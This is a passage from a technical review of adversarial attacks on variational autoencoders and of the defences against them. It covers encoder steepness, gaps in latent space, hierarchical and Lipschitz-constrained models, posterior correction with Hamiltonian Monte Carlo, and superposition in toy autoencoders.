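4. Split η into components along the eigenvectors of G. These are perpendicular directions that G only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. If η has components a₁, a₂ and so on, and the eigenvalues are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the expected squared movement is λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + ….
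5. Fix the length of η, so that the sum of the aᵢ² is constant. The movement is then greatest when the whole perturbation lies along the first eigenvector.

A perturbation of length 0.1 along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 25 moves the code by a root-mean-square distance of 0.5. If the encoder's standard deviation is constant, the second term of G vanishes and the top eigenvector is the direction with the largest singular value of J_μ. The codes for the original and perturbed inputs use the same random draw, so G measures how far the encoder's Gaussian moves and how much its width changes, without the scatter that two separate draws would add.

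Kuzina and colleagues had earlier used an attack that maximises ‖J_μ η‖² alone. Because different starting points led to different altered images, they computed six for each original. If one singular value were clearly the largest, the attack would have only two maxima, the top direction and its opposite. The variety suggests that several of the largest singular values were almost equal, although searches that stopped too early could also explain it.

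A large movement in latent space matters only if it changes the decoder's output. The decoder's Jacobian J_g defines a metric on latent space, G_z = J_gᵀJ_g. Ignoring sampling noise, the combined metric on the input, J_μᵀG_zJ_μ, measures how far the reconstruction moves.

An encoder might stretch one input direction by 3 and another by 1, while the decoder stretches the two corresponding latent directions by 1 and 10. A perturbation of length 0.1 in the first direction then moves both the code and the reconstruction by 0.3. In the second direction, it moves the code by 0.1 and the reconstruction by 1. A latent attack would use the first direction, even though the second does more harm. This may partly explain why DRAW looked almost immune to latent attacks but much weaker against attacks on its output.

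The decoder has to undo the encoder's stretching of natural changes, so the stretching factor under the combined metric is close to 1 along the data manifold. A direction with a factor well above 1 must point at least partly off the manifold.

### Tests on digits and clothes

Khan and Storkey trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, computed G for each test image and took a single step along G's top eigenvector. At β = 1, a step size of 0.52 changed the reconstructions markedly while the input images looked almost the same. A step size of 0.74 degraded the reconstructions much more. The attack also worked on CelebA's celebrity faces.

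Khan and Storkey then trained models with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10 and computed two scores for each. The first was the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of G. It fell as β rose on both datasets, as the shrinking Jacobians in Camuto and colleagues' experiments suggested it would. Including the decoder's metric raised the spectral radius, but it still fell as β rose. With a small β, steps along any of the top five eigenvectors caused large reconstruction errors, so these encoders had several weak directions, like the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues attacked. With a larger β, the steps had to be longer to cause the same error.

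In the paper's formula for the attack, the perturbation is the step size times the eigenvalue times the eigenvector. If the experiments used this formula, the same step size changed the input more for models with larger eigenvalues, and this accounts for some of the difference between small and large β.

The second score was the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. Khan and Storkey took a low value to mean that the encoder is about equally sensitive in all directions. When the eigenvalues sum to 1, a low value is usually read the opposite way. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Khan and Storkey did not rescale the eigenvalues to sum to 1, so their score depends on both the size of the eigenvalues and how evenly they are distributed. The falling spectral radius is good evidence that a larger β makes the encoder less steep, but the falling entropy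 does not show that the remaining sensitivity is more evenly spread across directions.

### Empty regions in latent space

Khan and Storkey trace the vulnerability of VAEs to a mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. They explain the mismatch by splitting the KL penalty in two. Averaged over the dataset, the objective of an ordinary VAE becomes

reconstruction quality + average entropy of q(z|x) − cross-entropy between the aggregate posterior and the prior

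Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the second term favours a wide cloud of codes for every image. The cross-entropy is low when codes lie where the prior is dense, which for a standard Gaussian is near the origin. Reconstruction favours narrow clouds that do not overlap, and the compromise leaves the codes covering the prior unevenly.

Suppose the codes for sandals and the codes for bags form two clusters with a gap between them. The prior may assign plenty of probability to the gap, but the decoder has been trained on hardly any codes from it. If a small perturbation pushes a code into the gap, the output could be anything. A larger β reduces this mismatch between the prior and the training codes, and Khan and Storkey think this is why it protects the model.

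This explanation combines two separate properties. One is the encoder's steepness at a particular image, which determines how far a perturbation can move the code. The other is how empty the latent space is where the code lands. If the encoder is not steep, a small perturbation cannot move the code into a gap unless the code was already near its edge. A steep encoder can move the code across a gap into a well-populated cluster, where the decoder produces a clean image of the wrong thing. Experiments that vary only β cannot separate the two properties, because β changes both.

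Three kinds of evidence could distinguish them: what the decoder outputs after an attack, where the attacked codes lie relative to the codes of ordinary images, and how models behave when only one of the two properties changes.

### One image, many destinations

In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues used a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space so that they could plot it. They perturbed a single image several times, each time to match the latent code of a different target. The encoder mapped the altered images to widely separated regions of the space.

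A larger test on Fashion-MNIST paired 50 original images with 10 targets, with one altered image for each of the 500 pairs. On average, the altered images' reconstructions resembled those of the targets more than those of the originals, even for large β. Each target code came from a real picture of clothing, so it presumably lay in a region that the decoder handled well. An attacker who can reach such codes does not need to exploit gaps in the latent space.

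As β rose, the attacked codes were closer to the originals' codes, but the attacks still worked. Kuzina and colleagues measured this distance with a symmetric form of the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussians. A larger β widens these Gaussians and pulls them towards the same prior. This also brings the original and target codes closer together, so an attack can succeed with a smaller change in the code. A smaller latent change is therefore weak evidence of safety when comparing models with different values of β.

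In the same paper, Kuzina and colleagues attacked a published NVAE model trained on CelebA. NVAE is a hierarchical VAE with many levels of latent variables. The top levels capture a picture's overall layout, and the lower ones add detail. The researchers made 45 altered images from 15 originals and 3 targets, matching only the top one, two, four or eight levels to the target's. They scored the results with a perceptual similarity measure on which 1 means identical.

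| Levels matched | Latent distance moved | Reconstruction vs target's | Reconstruction vs original's | Altered input vs original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

Matching two levels worked best. The altered faces were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but their reconstructions took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile. Matching eight levels moved the latent variables furthest and had the weakest effect on the picture. Some of the larger distance may come from counting more levels, but the result still fits the argument about the decoder's metric, because moving the latent variables that control fine detail has little effect on whose face appears.

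Kuzina and colleagues computed several versions of an anomaly score, each using the prior instead of the encoder for a different number of levels. The altered faces scored as more anomalous than real ones on every version. The attacks therefore produced convincing faces from inputs to which the model as a whole assigned low probability.

### Where the attacked codes lie

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, tested more directly where attacked codes lie. They suspected that an attack moves a code to a region with low probability under the true posterior, the distribution of codes that the decoder and the prior together imply for an image. On MNIST, they compared the probabilities of the original and attacked codes given the original image. They then adjusted the attacked code with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling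 method that moves the code step by step towards regions with high probability under the true posterior for the altered image. This correction also made the attacked codes more probable for the original image.

A code can be improbable for one image without lying in an empty region. A code in the middle of the sandal cluster, for example, is very improbable for a picture of a bag, although the decoder was trained on many codes like it. Khan and Storkey cite this work as showing that attacks send codes to regions of low or zero density, but the comparison shows only that the code is wrong for the image, which could be true in a dense region too.

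The sampler is given only the altered image, yet on MNIST it raised the similarity between the reconstructions of altered and original images from 0.70 to 0.88 for an l∞ budget of 0.1, and from 0.36 to 0.76 for a budget of 0.2. The decoder and prior evidently still gave high probability to a code close to the right one, but the encoder had failed to find it. Kuzina and colleagues also proved that, under smoothness assumptions, the true posterior hardly changes when a perturbation is small enough, so an encoder that approximated it perfectly would hardly move the code either. The encoder's steepness therefore seems to be a flaw in its approximation rather than something the decoder and prior require. The correction helped less on Fashion-MNIST, where the similarity rose only from 0.59 to 0.66 at the smaller budget.

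The third kind of evidence requires a model in which steepness and the mismatch with the prior change in opposite directions. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* describes such a model, whose networks have a fixed Lipschitz constant, which limits how much they can amplify any change to any input. With a limit between about 5 and 10, these VAEs had larger margins on MNIST than a standard VAE. Their codes were also spread so widely that the aggregate posterior had little overlap with the prior, whereas the standard VAE's codes clustered tightly around the prior. If the mismatch with the prior were the main cause of vulnerability, the constrained models should have been less robust than the standard VAE.

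This comparison has a weakness too, because the limit applied to the decoder as well as the encoder. A decoder that changes slowly between neighbouring codes is less able to produce nonsensical images in a gap, so gaps may still matter when the decoder is steep. Khan and Storkey tried to fill the gaps by training on blends of pairs of images (mixup). This lowered the spectral radius, but it also smoothed the encoder.

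Together, the experiments support the view that steepness is the condition that makes an attack with a small perturbation possible, because the perturbation must first move the code. Gaps affect what happens after the code moves. They can explain the implausible pictures that Kos and colleagues got from their classifier attack, but not the clean target faces from NVAE.

### How far the local theory reaches

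Both the bound and the eigenvector result replace the encoder with its linear approximation at one image. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, which are common, this approximation is exact until the perturbation crosses into another linear piece. The steepest direction can then change, and an iterative attack can follow the change while a single-step attack cannot. A Lipschitz limit holds everywhere, so it doesn't need the approximation, but the margins it guarantees are often far smaller than those attacks suggest.

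These results can be limited to very small perturbations. The illustrative margin of 0.064, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, is 0.0023 per pixel, less than one brightness step. The l∞ budget of 0.1 in Kuzina and colleagues' 2022 experiments allows an l2 length of up to 2.8, more than 40 times as much. The top eigenvector is the best direction for a fixed l2 length, but under an l∞ budget the attacker does best by changing nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, which generally gives a different perturbation.

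At these larger budgets, raising β helps less consistently than the local measurements suggest. In the 2022 experiments, Kuzina and colleagues trained models with β set to 2, 5 and 10 and reported results for the most robust model. At the 0.1 budget, the similarity between attacked and original reconstructions was higher than for an ordinary VAE on MNIST (0.75 compared with 0.70) and much higher on a coloured version of MNIST (0.75 compared with 0.36). It was lower on Fashion-MNIST (0.52 compared with 0.59), even though this is one of the two datasets on which Khan and Storkey found that the largest eigenvalue, and so the encoder's local steepness, falls steadily with β.

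Attack results can also make an encoder look less steep than it is. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that layers with singular values near zero weaken the gradients that an attack follows, so the search can stop at a poor perturbation. Correcting for this made little difference on a β-VAE but increased the damage to NVAE's output by 38 to 57 per cent.

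Most direct tests of the geometric theory used small networks and images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that is vulnerable to latent attacks, takes images with hundreds of times as many values. For an encoder of that size, G has hundreds of thousands of rows and columns, so computing it in full for every image is impractical. Finding only its top eigenvector takes much less computation, because standard methods need only the product of G with one vector at a time.

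## Variational autoencoders rebuilt to resist attack

Researchers have changed VAEs in several ways to make them harder to attack. Each change mainly addresses one suspected cause of the weakness: a steep encoder, too little encoder noise, gaps between the codes, or codes that are wrong for their image. The results therefore also test the geometric explanations, provided the attacks used were strong enough.

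### Penalising dependence between coordinates

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, start from a hypothetical VAE whose encoder adds almost no noise. Such a model can work like a lookup table, with a precise code for each training image, and nothing in training forces neighbouring codes to stand for similar images. A small change to the input can then move the code a long way, and a small change to the code can produce a completely different image. Noise counteracts this because it can make the codes of different images overlap. The decoder then can't tell which image a code came from, so it makes smaller errors when images with overlapping codes look alike.

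Raising β adds noise, but it also gives reconstruction less weight in training. Willetts and colleagues wanted a more selective penalty and chose the total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent coordinates depend on each other across the dataset:

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior and q(zⱼ) is its marginal distribution for coordinate j. The total correlation is zero when the coordinates are independent. The β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation part of the KL penalty by β. On CelebA with β = 10, its encoder added more noise than a β-VAE's.

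The selective penalty also costs less in reconstruction quality when β is large, as Kuzina and colleagues found on MNIST in 2022:

| β | Reconstruction error, β-VAE | Reconstruction error, β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary VAE) | 579 | 579 |
| 2 | 824 | 828 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,325 |
| 10 | 2,499 | 1,686 |

Willetts and colleagues ran latent attacks on β-TCVAEs trained on simple shapes, chairs and 3D faces. They measured the attacker's final loss, which is higher when the attack ends further from its target. This loss rose with β on all three datasets, though in many cases it fell again when β became too large. The number of latent coordinates, between 4 and 128, had little effect. Researchers designed the penalty weighted by β so that each coordinate would control one visible property, but the more robust models were not noticeably better at that. Extra noise and smoothness more likely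 explain the improved robustness.

Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the penalty. With an l∞ budget of 0.1, the similarity between attacked and original reconstructions on MNIST was 0.70 with or without the penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty lowered it from 0.59 to 0.52. The penalty helped on MNIST at a budget of 0.2, raising the similarity from 0.36 to 0.46.

The type of attack may explain the disagreement. Willetts and colleagues measured how close the attacker came to a chosen target, while Kuzina and colleagues measured any damage to the reconstruction. In one example from Willetts and colleagues, the attack was meant to turn a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The β-TCVAE's reconstruction didn't look like Wintour, but it was also a poor picture of Jackman, so the defence succeeded by the first measure and failed by the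 second.

The 2022 results for the plain β-VAE also need a correction. The main table gives a similarity of 0.75 on coloured MNIST at the 0.1 budget, but the appendix gives 0.50. The main table's β-VAE values for coloured MNIST are identical to those for ordinary MNIST, so they were probably copied by mistake. Even 0.50 is better than the ordinary VAE's 0.36.

### A hierarchy of latent variables

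To get sharper reconstructions, Willetts and colleagues turned to hierarchical VAEs. Their first attempt, a chain of latent variables in which only the bottom layer feeds the decoder, failed because an attacker who controls that layer controls the output image. Their next model, the Seatbelt-VAE, connects every layer to the decoder and applies the total-correlation penalty to the top layer.

Each model was tested against three kinds of attack, 500 times each: two latent attacks that used different distance measures, and one attack on the output. The latent attacks targeted all layers at once, which worked better than targeting only the top or bottom layer. In four-layer Seatbelt-VAEs, raising β to its largest values multiplied the attacker's final loss on chairs and faces by about 10 million.

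That figure exaggerates the effect on the picture. The loss is a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the distance between two codes, so increasing the distance about 3,000 times multiplies the loss by 10 million. A more direct measure, the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, only doubled.

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the underlying VAE. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before and during the attack.

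| Dataset | VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |

On CIFAR10, the protection lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 9 percentage points. Reconstructions degraded less than with a single layer. On CelebA, a four-layer Seatbelt-VAE with β = 20 preserved facial details that the β-TCVAE lost.

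### Filling gaps with blended images

Khan and Storkey addressed the gaps in latent space directly with mixup. Their training procedure takes two images xᵢ and xⱼ with codes zᵢ and zⱼ, draws a random number α between 0 and 1, and blends both pairs in the same proportion:

xₘ = αxᵢ + (1 − α)xⱼ and zₘ = αzᵢ + (1 − α)zⱼ

It then adds a penalty to the VAE's training loss:

‖zₘ − f(xₘ)‖ + ‖g(zₘ) − xₘ‖

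where f is the encoder and g the decoder. The second term trains the decoder on codes between those of real images. If there is a gap between the sandals and the bags, the decoder learns to fill it with double exposures of a sandal and a bag, and an attack that lands there no longer produces arbitrary output.

The first term limits how sharply the code changes as the image changes. If two images are 10 apart in pixel space and their codes are 4 apart, the code should move at a steady rate of 0.4 per unit along the line between the images. But mixup's blends only cover directions that lead from one training image to another. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, and so are the corners of their blends. Mixup therefore gives the encoder hardly any training for an attack that brightens a corner.

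Mixup made the encoder less steep without visibly harming the reconstructions. Khan and Storkey tested it with steps along the top five eigenvectors, which is a weaker test than an iterative attack. They note that some gaps may remain, depending on the penalty weight and dataset size.

### Encoding the decoder's own output

An ordinary VAE's encoder is trained only on the training images, so training does not determine how it encodes slightly different images, including those its own decoder produces. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit with a standard VAE, and the picture drifted away from the original.

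The AVAE adds a second pass during training. The encoder maps an image x to a code z, the decoder turns z into an image x̃, and the encoder maps x̃ to a new code z′. An extra loss term penalizes z′ for being far from z, using the negative log-density of z′ under a Gaussian with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ² in each coordinate. With ρ = 0.975, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so a distance of 1 from ρz in one coordinate raises the loss by about 10, while a distance of 0.1 raises it by about 0.1. Another term keeps the encoder's distribution over codes for x̃ from becoming too narrow. Training treats the decoder as fixed when computing the gradients of these extra terms, so they change only the encoder.

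This defence mainly addresses inaccuracy in the encoder's approximate posterior. If the decoder generated x̃ from z, an accurate encoder should map x̃ to a code near z. The extra training also makes the encoder less sensitive to changes in its input, since it has to give similar codes to an image and its imperfect copy.

To measure robustness, Cemgil and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the codes and used projected gradient descent to alter images until its prediction changed. They compared the AVAE with their earlier "smooth encoder", which learns to resist attacks run during training. Researchers have since applied this approach to image tokenizers. The table shows how often the classifier correctly identified the digit on coloured MNIST. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID indicates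 better images.

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Relative training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 12.4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 | 13.0 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 | 11.7 |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 | 15.5 |

The smooth encoder trained at an attack budget of 0.1 had almost no protection at 0.2, while the AVAE, which was trained without attacks, lost accuracy more gradually. The AVAE had a worse FID, but its reconstruction error hardly rose. Cemgil and colleagues also retrained the encoder of a finished VAE using only images from its decoder, which raised accuracy at the 0.1 budget from 5.8 to 72.8 per cent.

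On CelebA, an attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy at detecting a moustache only from 96.1 to 91.5 per cent, but it reduced accuracy at detecting a smile from 77.7 to 3.6 per cent. Few faces in CelebA have a moustache, so a classifier that almost always answers "no" scores well, and its answers are hard to change. The smile result is more informative because about half the faces are smiling.

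Kuzina and colleagues questioned the image quality figures reported by Cemgil and colleagues. On coloured MNIST, Kuzina's group's own VAE had a reconstruction error of 261 and an FID of 2.1, compared with about 1,370 and 12 to 15 for most of the earlier models. They suspected a mistake in the earlier work and contacted Cemgil's group. The plain VAE in that work had the same high error, so the AVAE's extra terms can't be the cause. But if the figures are right, the robust models started from a VAE that discarded a lot of detail, and such a model may be easier to protect.

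### Limiting steepness in advance

The defences above make attacks harder in experiments but guarantee nothing. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* fixes the steepness before training and derives a margin that holds for every input. Let b be the largest factor by which the encoder's mean can stretch any change, a the same factor for the decoder, and σ the vector of the encoder's standard deviations, which the designer also sets. The simpler of the paper's two bounds follows from five steps:

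1. A perturbation of length d moves the mean code by at most bd.
2. The codes for the original and altered images are separate random draws. Their expected squared distance is at most b²d² + 4‖σ‖².
3. The decoder stretches this distance by at most a, so the reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes differ by more than r/a.
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected squared distance divided by (r/a)².
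5. Suppose the reconstructions must stay within r of each other with probability ε. Setting the bound from step 4 equal to 1 − ε and solving for d gives the margin.

R ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

With r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the guaranteed margin is about 0.22 if a and b are both 5, and about 0.05 if both are 10.

To enforce the limits, training repeatedly adjusts each layer's weight matrix so that all its singular values are close to 1. Each layer then multiplies its output by a fixed factor, which is 2 in a network with three layers and a limit of 8. The activation function only sorts values within groups, so it doesn't amplify changes.

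The guarantee is weak in practice. A margin of 0.22 is less than a tenth of the average change made by Kos and colleagues' latent attacks on MNIST. An r of 8 also allows the reconstruction to change by 0.29 per pixel (root mean square), enough to alter a digit badly.

Reconstruction quality fell as the margins grew. Steepness limits below about 5 damaged the reconstructions too much, and models with limits above about 10 were no more robust than a standard VAE. In principle, the product of the two limits, ab, could be as low as 1 and still allow copying, because the decoder only has to undo the encoder's shrinking, but the useful limits allow products of 25 to 100. The constrained encoders also spread their codes widely, which makes it harder to generate new images from random codes, though raising β reduced the spread.

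### Correcting the code after the attack

Kuzina and colleagues left the trained VAE unchanged and corrected its codes afterwards with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampler starts from the encoder's code for the altered image xₐ and treats

U(z) = −log p(xₐ|z) − log p(z)

as the height of a landscape. It gives the code a random push, follows its path across the landscape for a few small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. After many repetitions, the code tends to settle in low regions, where the decoder and the prior agree that it suits the image.

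This defence corrects the wrong posterior more directly than the others. Kuzina and colleagues proved that the distance between the corrected distribution and the encoder's distribution for the unaltered image is at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as the sampler runs longer, the second measures how badly the encoder approximates the true posterior for the unaltered image, and the third approaches zero as the perturbation shrinks. A more flexible encoder can reduce the second term, which is one reason to expect hierarchical VAEs to be more robust.

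The largest gain was on coloured MNIST, where the correction raised the similarity between attacked and original reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.96 at an attack budget of 0.1. It also reduced the reconstruction error on unaltered MNIST images from 579 to 478.

With the 1,000 sampling steps used in the experiments, the correction increased the time NVAE took to reconstruct a CelebA face from 0.43 to 63 seconds. It also made classifiers that take the codes as input less accurate on unattacked images. On coloured MNIST, accuracy fell from 100 to 42 per cent on unattacked digits and rose only from 4 to 16 per cent under attack at the 0.1 budget. The classifier had been trained on the encoder's mean codes, and the sampler moves codes away from those means even when the picture stays the same.

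In most of these tests, the attacker didn't know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that included the sampler. It largely failed, because the reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the inputs were. It changed the output substantially only with very large budgets, and then by altering the input so much that a 4 became a recognisable 0 or 9. That is close to ideal behaviour for a defence. But the sampler follows a new random path each time, so the attacker's gradient keeps changing, and the attack may have failed for that reason alone.

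### Attacks that stall

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues studied how a search can fail even though a damaging perturbation exists. To find out how the input affects the output, an attack computes a gradient at the output and passes it back through every layer:

gradient at the input = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₙᵀ v

Here v is the gradient at the output and Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k. If the gradient reaches a layer along a direction with a singular value of 0.001, only a thousandth of it passes back to earlier layers. A layer is called ill-conditioned when its largest singular value is many times its smallest.

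The faint gradient at the starting point is accurate, because a tiny change in that direction has little effect. But the budget allows larger changes, and after one of these the network may respond quite differently. A search that starts with almost no gradient to follow may never reach those larger changes.

Their method, GRILL, measures how much the representation has changed after each layer, δₖ, and how much the final output has changed, δ*. It then maximises the product δ* · Σδₖ, whose gradient is

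(Σδₖ)∇δ* + δ*Σ∇δₖ

Suppose the final output has moved by 4 and the layers by a total of 10, while the gradient of δ* has shrunk to 0.001 and the layers' gradients add up to 0.5. The first part of the sum contributes 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, and the second contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The search can continue using the gradients from layers that the ill-conditioned ones don't block.

This doesn't fully explain the method's success. If ∇δ* vanished completely, GRILL would push in the same direction as an attack that simply adds up the layer changes. Yet GRILL clearly beat that attack on NVAE and on DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion model as its decoder. So the small remaining output gradient, or the changing weight that the product gives to different stages of the search, must also matter.

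Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues mostly used universal attacks, which add the same perturbation to every image, and measured the average damage on 2,000 images. The table shows how much more damage GRILL did than the strongest conventional attack, first on the plain model and then on the model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correction. The masked autoencoder in the last row learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

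| Model | Ill-conditioned layers | Extra damage, no defence | Extra damage, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Mild | About none | Up to 78% |
| β-TCVAE | Mild | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 38–57% | Up to 102% |
| DiffAE | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 14–16% | Up to 15% |
| Masked autoencoder | Mild | About none | None |

The comparison tested NVAE and DiffAE only against latent attacks, because attacking the output requires running the decoder at every step, which takes too much computation. A good attack on the output might have closed part of the gap.

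The results cast most doubt on the sampling defence. It had seemed very hard to overcome when Kuzina and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack, but on NVAE with the defence in place, GRILL did up to twice as much damage as the best conventional attack. The defence still helped, since even GRILL did less damage with it than without it.

The Seatbelt-VAE's figures are also uncertain. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not test it, but of the five autoencoders they did test, the hierarchical one, NVAE, had the most widespread ill-conditioning. Willetts and colleagues noticed that attacks on the Seatbelt-VAE barely changed the input image, and concluded that the model was too robust for the attacker to make progress. A stalled search would also leave the image almost unchanged and the attacker's loss very high.

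The results for single-layer β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs are more reliable, because GRILL was only slightly more effective than other attacks when these models had no extra defence. GRILL was not tested on the AVAE, and the evidence for that model's robustness still comes from ordinary projected gradient descent attacks.

The Lipschitz guarantee does not depend on any attack, so it holds even if an attack's search stalls. Stalling is also less likely to explain the larger margins measured for those models, because their weight matrices have no singular values near zero. But the experiments used only three-layer networks with ten latent coordinates, and small greyscale images of digits and clothes.

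## A toy autoencoder whose features share dimensions

A trained VAE can have a steep encoder, gaps in its latent space and inaccurate codes at once, so experiments on it rarely isolate one cause. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied an autoencoder simple enough to analyse by hand. It has no prior and adds no noise to its codes. Its only difficulty is that its inputs contain more features than its code has dimensions.

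A feature here means a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge or a dog's floppy ear. The toy model skips the work of finding features in a picture and receives a list of feature values, x, directly. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The encoder is a matrix W. The decoder is the same matrix transposed, followed by a bias b and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

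h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With five features and a two-dimensional code h, each column of W is an arrow in the plane. The encoder adds the arrows of the active features, each scaled by its feature's value. The decoder reads each feature back by taking the inner product of the code with that feature's arrow. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

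At most two arrows in a plane can be at right angles to each other. If the model stores a third feature, its arrow must overlap with at least one of the others, so activating one feature also changes the readout of another. This unwanted change is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition never helps without the ReLU. Representing a feature lowers the loss, but every squared overlap between features raises it, so the best solution keeps as many features as there are dimensions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error when the affected feature is absent, because the decoder sets negative outputs to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The remaining errors mostly occur when several features are active together, which is rare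 when features are sparse. If each of five features is active 10 per cent of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8 per cent of inputs.

A model trained with all five features always active gave the two most important ones perpendicular arrows and ignored the other three. A model trained at 80 per cent sparsity stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, the model stored all five, and the arrows formed a regular pentagon.

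### Attacking the pentagon by hand

Call the features A to E in order around the pentagon, and give each arrow length 1. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. A overlaps with its neighbours B and E by 0.309 and with C and D, which point mostly the other way, by −0.809. Before the bias and ReLU, an input change δ moves the readout of A by

δ_A + 0.309 δ_B − 0.809 δ_C − 0.809 δ_D + 0.309 δ_E

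For a fixed l2 length ε, this sum is largest when each input changes in proportion to its overlap with A.

| Feature | Overlap with A | Best change to the input | Effect on A's readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.632ε | 0.632ε |
| B | 0.309 | 0.195ε | 0.060ε |
| C | −0.809 | −0.512ε | 0.414ε |
| D | −0.809 | −0.512ε | 0.414ε |
| E | 0.309 | 0.195ε | 0.060ε |

The squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so the total effect is √2.5 ε ≈ 1.58ε. If the five features had five separate dimensions, the attacker could move A's readout only by changing A itself, and the effect would be ε. In the pentagon, 60 per cent of the effect comes from features unrelated to A. Superposition is therefore one way for an encoder to acquire steep directions. Both singular values of the pentagon's W are 1.58, while those of an encoder with separate dimensions are all 1.

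If C and D are inactive, this attack makes them negative, which never happens in the training data. But an attacker who must keep every input nonnegative can still do nearly as much harm. When only A is active, lowering A while raising C and D reduces A's readout by 1.52ε. The ReLU gives some protection only when A is inactive, because it then outputs zero unless the change is large enough to overcome the negative bias.

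### More features per dimension, more damage

Elhage and colleagues trained models at many levels of sparsity and attacked each with an l2 budget of 10 per cent of the average input length. Searching for attacks by gradient worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs output zero 99 per cent of the time and pass no gradient back when they do. So they calculated the best attack on each feature directly, as in the pentagon example, and kept the most damaging one.

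Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This may be because damage, if measured as squared error, grows with the square of the amplification. For the pentagon, that square is 2.5, which equals its number of features per dimension (five features in two dimensions). More training data would not help, since superposition remains the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

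Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a gradient attack that starts from a little random noise. Across 30 models, vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked drop where the features formed opposite pairs. They also tried the reverse intervention by training models on attacked inputs as well as clean ones (adversarial training). At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap was twice as large without adversarial training.

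In the toy model, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. Neither intervention completely isolates this relationship. Varying the sparsity also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs let a change through. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

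The toy model cannot show how much superposition matters in a large network. In the toy model, an attacker changes features directly, whereas someone attacking an image model changes pixels, and many nonlinear layers determine which features those pixels can affect. Superposition in a large network is also hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the network's features. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how many real adversarial examples superposition explains.

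### Tests on classifiers

Researchers later looked for the same mechanism in classifiers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, began with an artificial task in which each input lists evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Because they could recompute the correct answer after every attack, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's output but not the correct answer.

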